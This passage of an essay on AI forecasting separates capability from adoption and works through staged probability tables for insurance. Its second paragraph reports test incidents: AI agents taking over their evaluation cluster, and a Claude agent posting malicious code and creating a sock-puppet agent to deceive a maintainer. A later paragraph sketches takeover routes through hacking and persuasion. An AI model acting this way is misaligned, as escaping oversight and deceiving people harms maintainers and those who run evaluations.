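A forecast can also mix claims about capability and adoption. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026) reports his explanation that this had happened at Anthropic but not yet everywhere. The forecast was arguably right about what AI could do at one company but wrong about adoption. In the same interview, he gave a 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years,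 which is a claim about capability alone.

Some AI risks depend only on what models can do inside a laboratory. The models that sped up Anthropic's research were unreleased, so no customer had adopted them. Serious incidents have also happened during tests. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes another, in which a Claude agent in a British government evaluation posted malicious code on a public site, then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. Slow adoption by insurers or factories would not have prevented either incident.

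Adoption still affects how much harm such a system could do. The routes to a takeover that Christiano describes include hacking and persuasion, which need only a network connection, and drones and robots, which someone has to manufacture. The slow spread of physical machines somewhat protects against the routes that depend on them.

### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

AI has two advantages over electricity and factory robots: it spreads as software, and it can do some of the work of installing itself. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares it with the World Wide Web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Most office work had likewise moved onto computers before ChatGPT appeared. An AI agent can also clean up a company's data, connect old programs and write training material. These tasks make up much of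 the complementary investment that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

Suppose a hospital needs five years to adopt a system, with three for technical work and two for approvals, contracts and winning the trust of staff. If AI cuts the technical work to a tenth of the time, the project takes 2.3 years. Even if the technical work were instant, the project would still take two years. Adoption would then be more than twice as fast as the historical record suggests, but still much slower than progress in the laboratory.

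The two years are not necessarily fixed. A new company built around AI has no old process to replace, and could take customers from firms that are still negotiating with their staff. But it would still need a licence or a safety trial.

So far, the share of firms using AI has grown quickly, but most executives see no effect on productivity. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that this is partly because today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. He expects automated research to supply those abilities. If it does, past adoption rates will be a poor guide to future adoption, but his forecast about capability is not yet evidence of how quickly firms will adopt AI.

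### A forecast in four stages

The forecast "AI will transform this industry within five years" combines all of these questions. For insurance, it could be split into four stages with thresholds for the end of 2031. The probabilities are invented, and each assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

| Stage | Threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI settles ordinary claims as well as an experienced handler in a test | 0.8 |
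| Product | Insurers can buy a system that does this reliably | 0.7 |
| Adoption | Half of insurers use it for most claims | 0.4 |
| Impact | The industry's cost per claim falls by a quarter | 0.5 |

The chance of all four is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.112,

or about 11%. A forecaster who is confident about the technology can therefore still think the transformation unlikely. For a risk that arises inside a laboratory, only the capability stage would matter.

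Calculations like this can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten stages with an 80% chance each give 11% as well, and a sceptic can always think of another stage. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, but people tend to judge each stage separately.

Suppose that AI progress over the five years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that the pace affects every stage.

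| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Product | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Adoption | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Impact | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All four | 48% | 0.7% | 24% |

The stage averages are the same as before, but the chance of all four is 24%. If half of insurers have adopted the system by 2031, progress has probably been fast, which also makes a large effect on costs more likely. A forecaster who accounted for this would have given the stages probabilities of 80%, 74%, 53% and 77%, which multiply to 24%.

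New insurers that use AI for everything might also cut the industry's costs, even if few existing insurers adopted the system. If this second route has a 20% chance when progress is fast and none when it is slow, and is otherwise independent of the first, the total probability rises to about 29%. The original probabilities for the individual stages are therefore compatible with totals from 11% to 29%, depending on how the stages are connected.

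### What to watch through 2028

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Would favour rapid change | Would favour slower change |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing at leading laboratories | AI sets the direction of research and companies stop hiring researchers | Companies still compete for human researchers |
| Pace of progress, measured at several companies | Well above twice the old rate and rising | Steady at about twice the old rate, or falling |
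| Length of tasks AI completes in real work | Catches up with the benchmarks | Falls further behind |
| AI in mathematics | Opens up new fields that mathematicians take up | Still mostly proves statements people have posed |
| Work where mistakes are costly | Hospitals widely let AI report scans without a doctor | A professional still signs nearly everything |
| Productivity at firms that use AI | Most executives report a clear gain | Most still report none |

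The first four rows mainly test forecasts of capability, and the last two test the normal-technology argument. One test for the first row is whether OpenAI meets its goal of building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning.

A few likely events would do little to show whose forecast is right. Robots that fold laundry at human speed would be a large advance, but Erdil already expects them by the end of 2027. Slow adoption during 2027 would not count against Christiano, because his warning does not depend on ordinary firms using AI. But BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" of a natural slowdown within four years, so a clear slowdown before 2029 would count against him.

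A deliberate slowdown, which Amodei has called for, would leave several forecasts untested. The "AI 2027" team's dates and Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence both assume that companies keep developing AI. If companies pause in 2027 and there is no superhuman AI researcher in 2028, that will not show that those forecasts were wrong.
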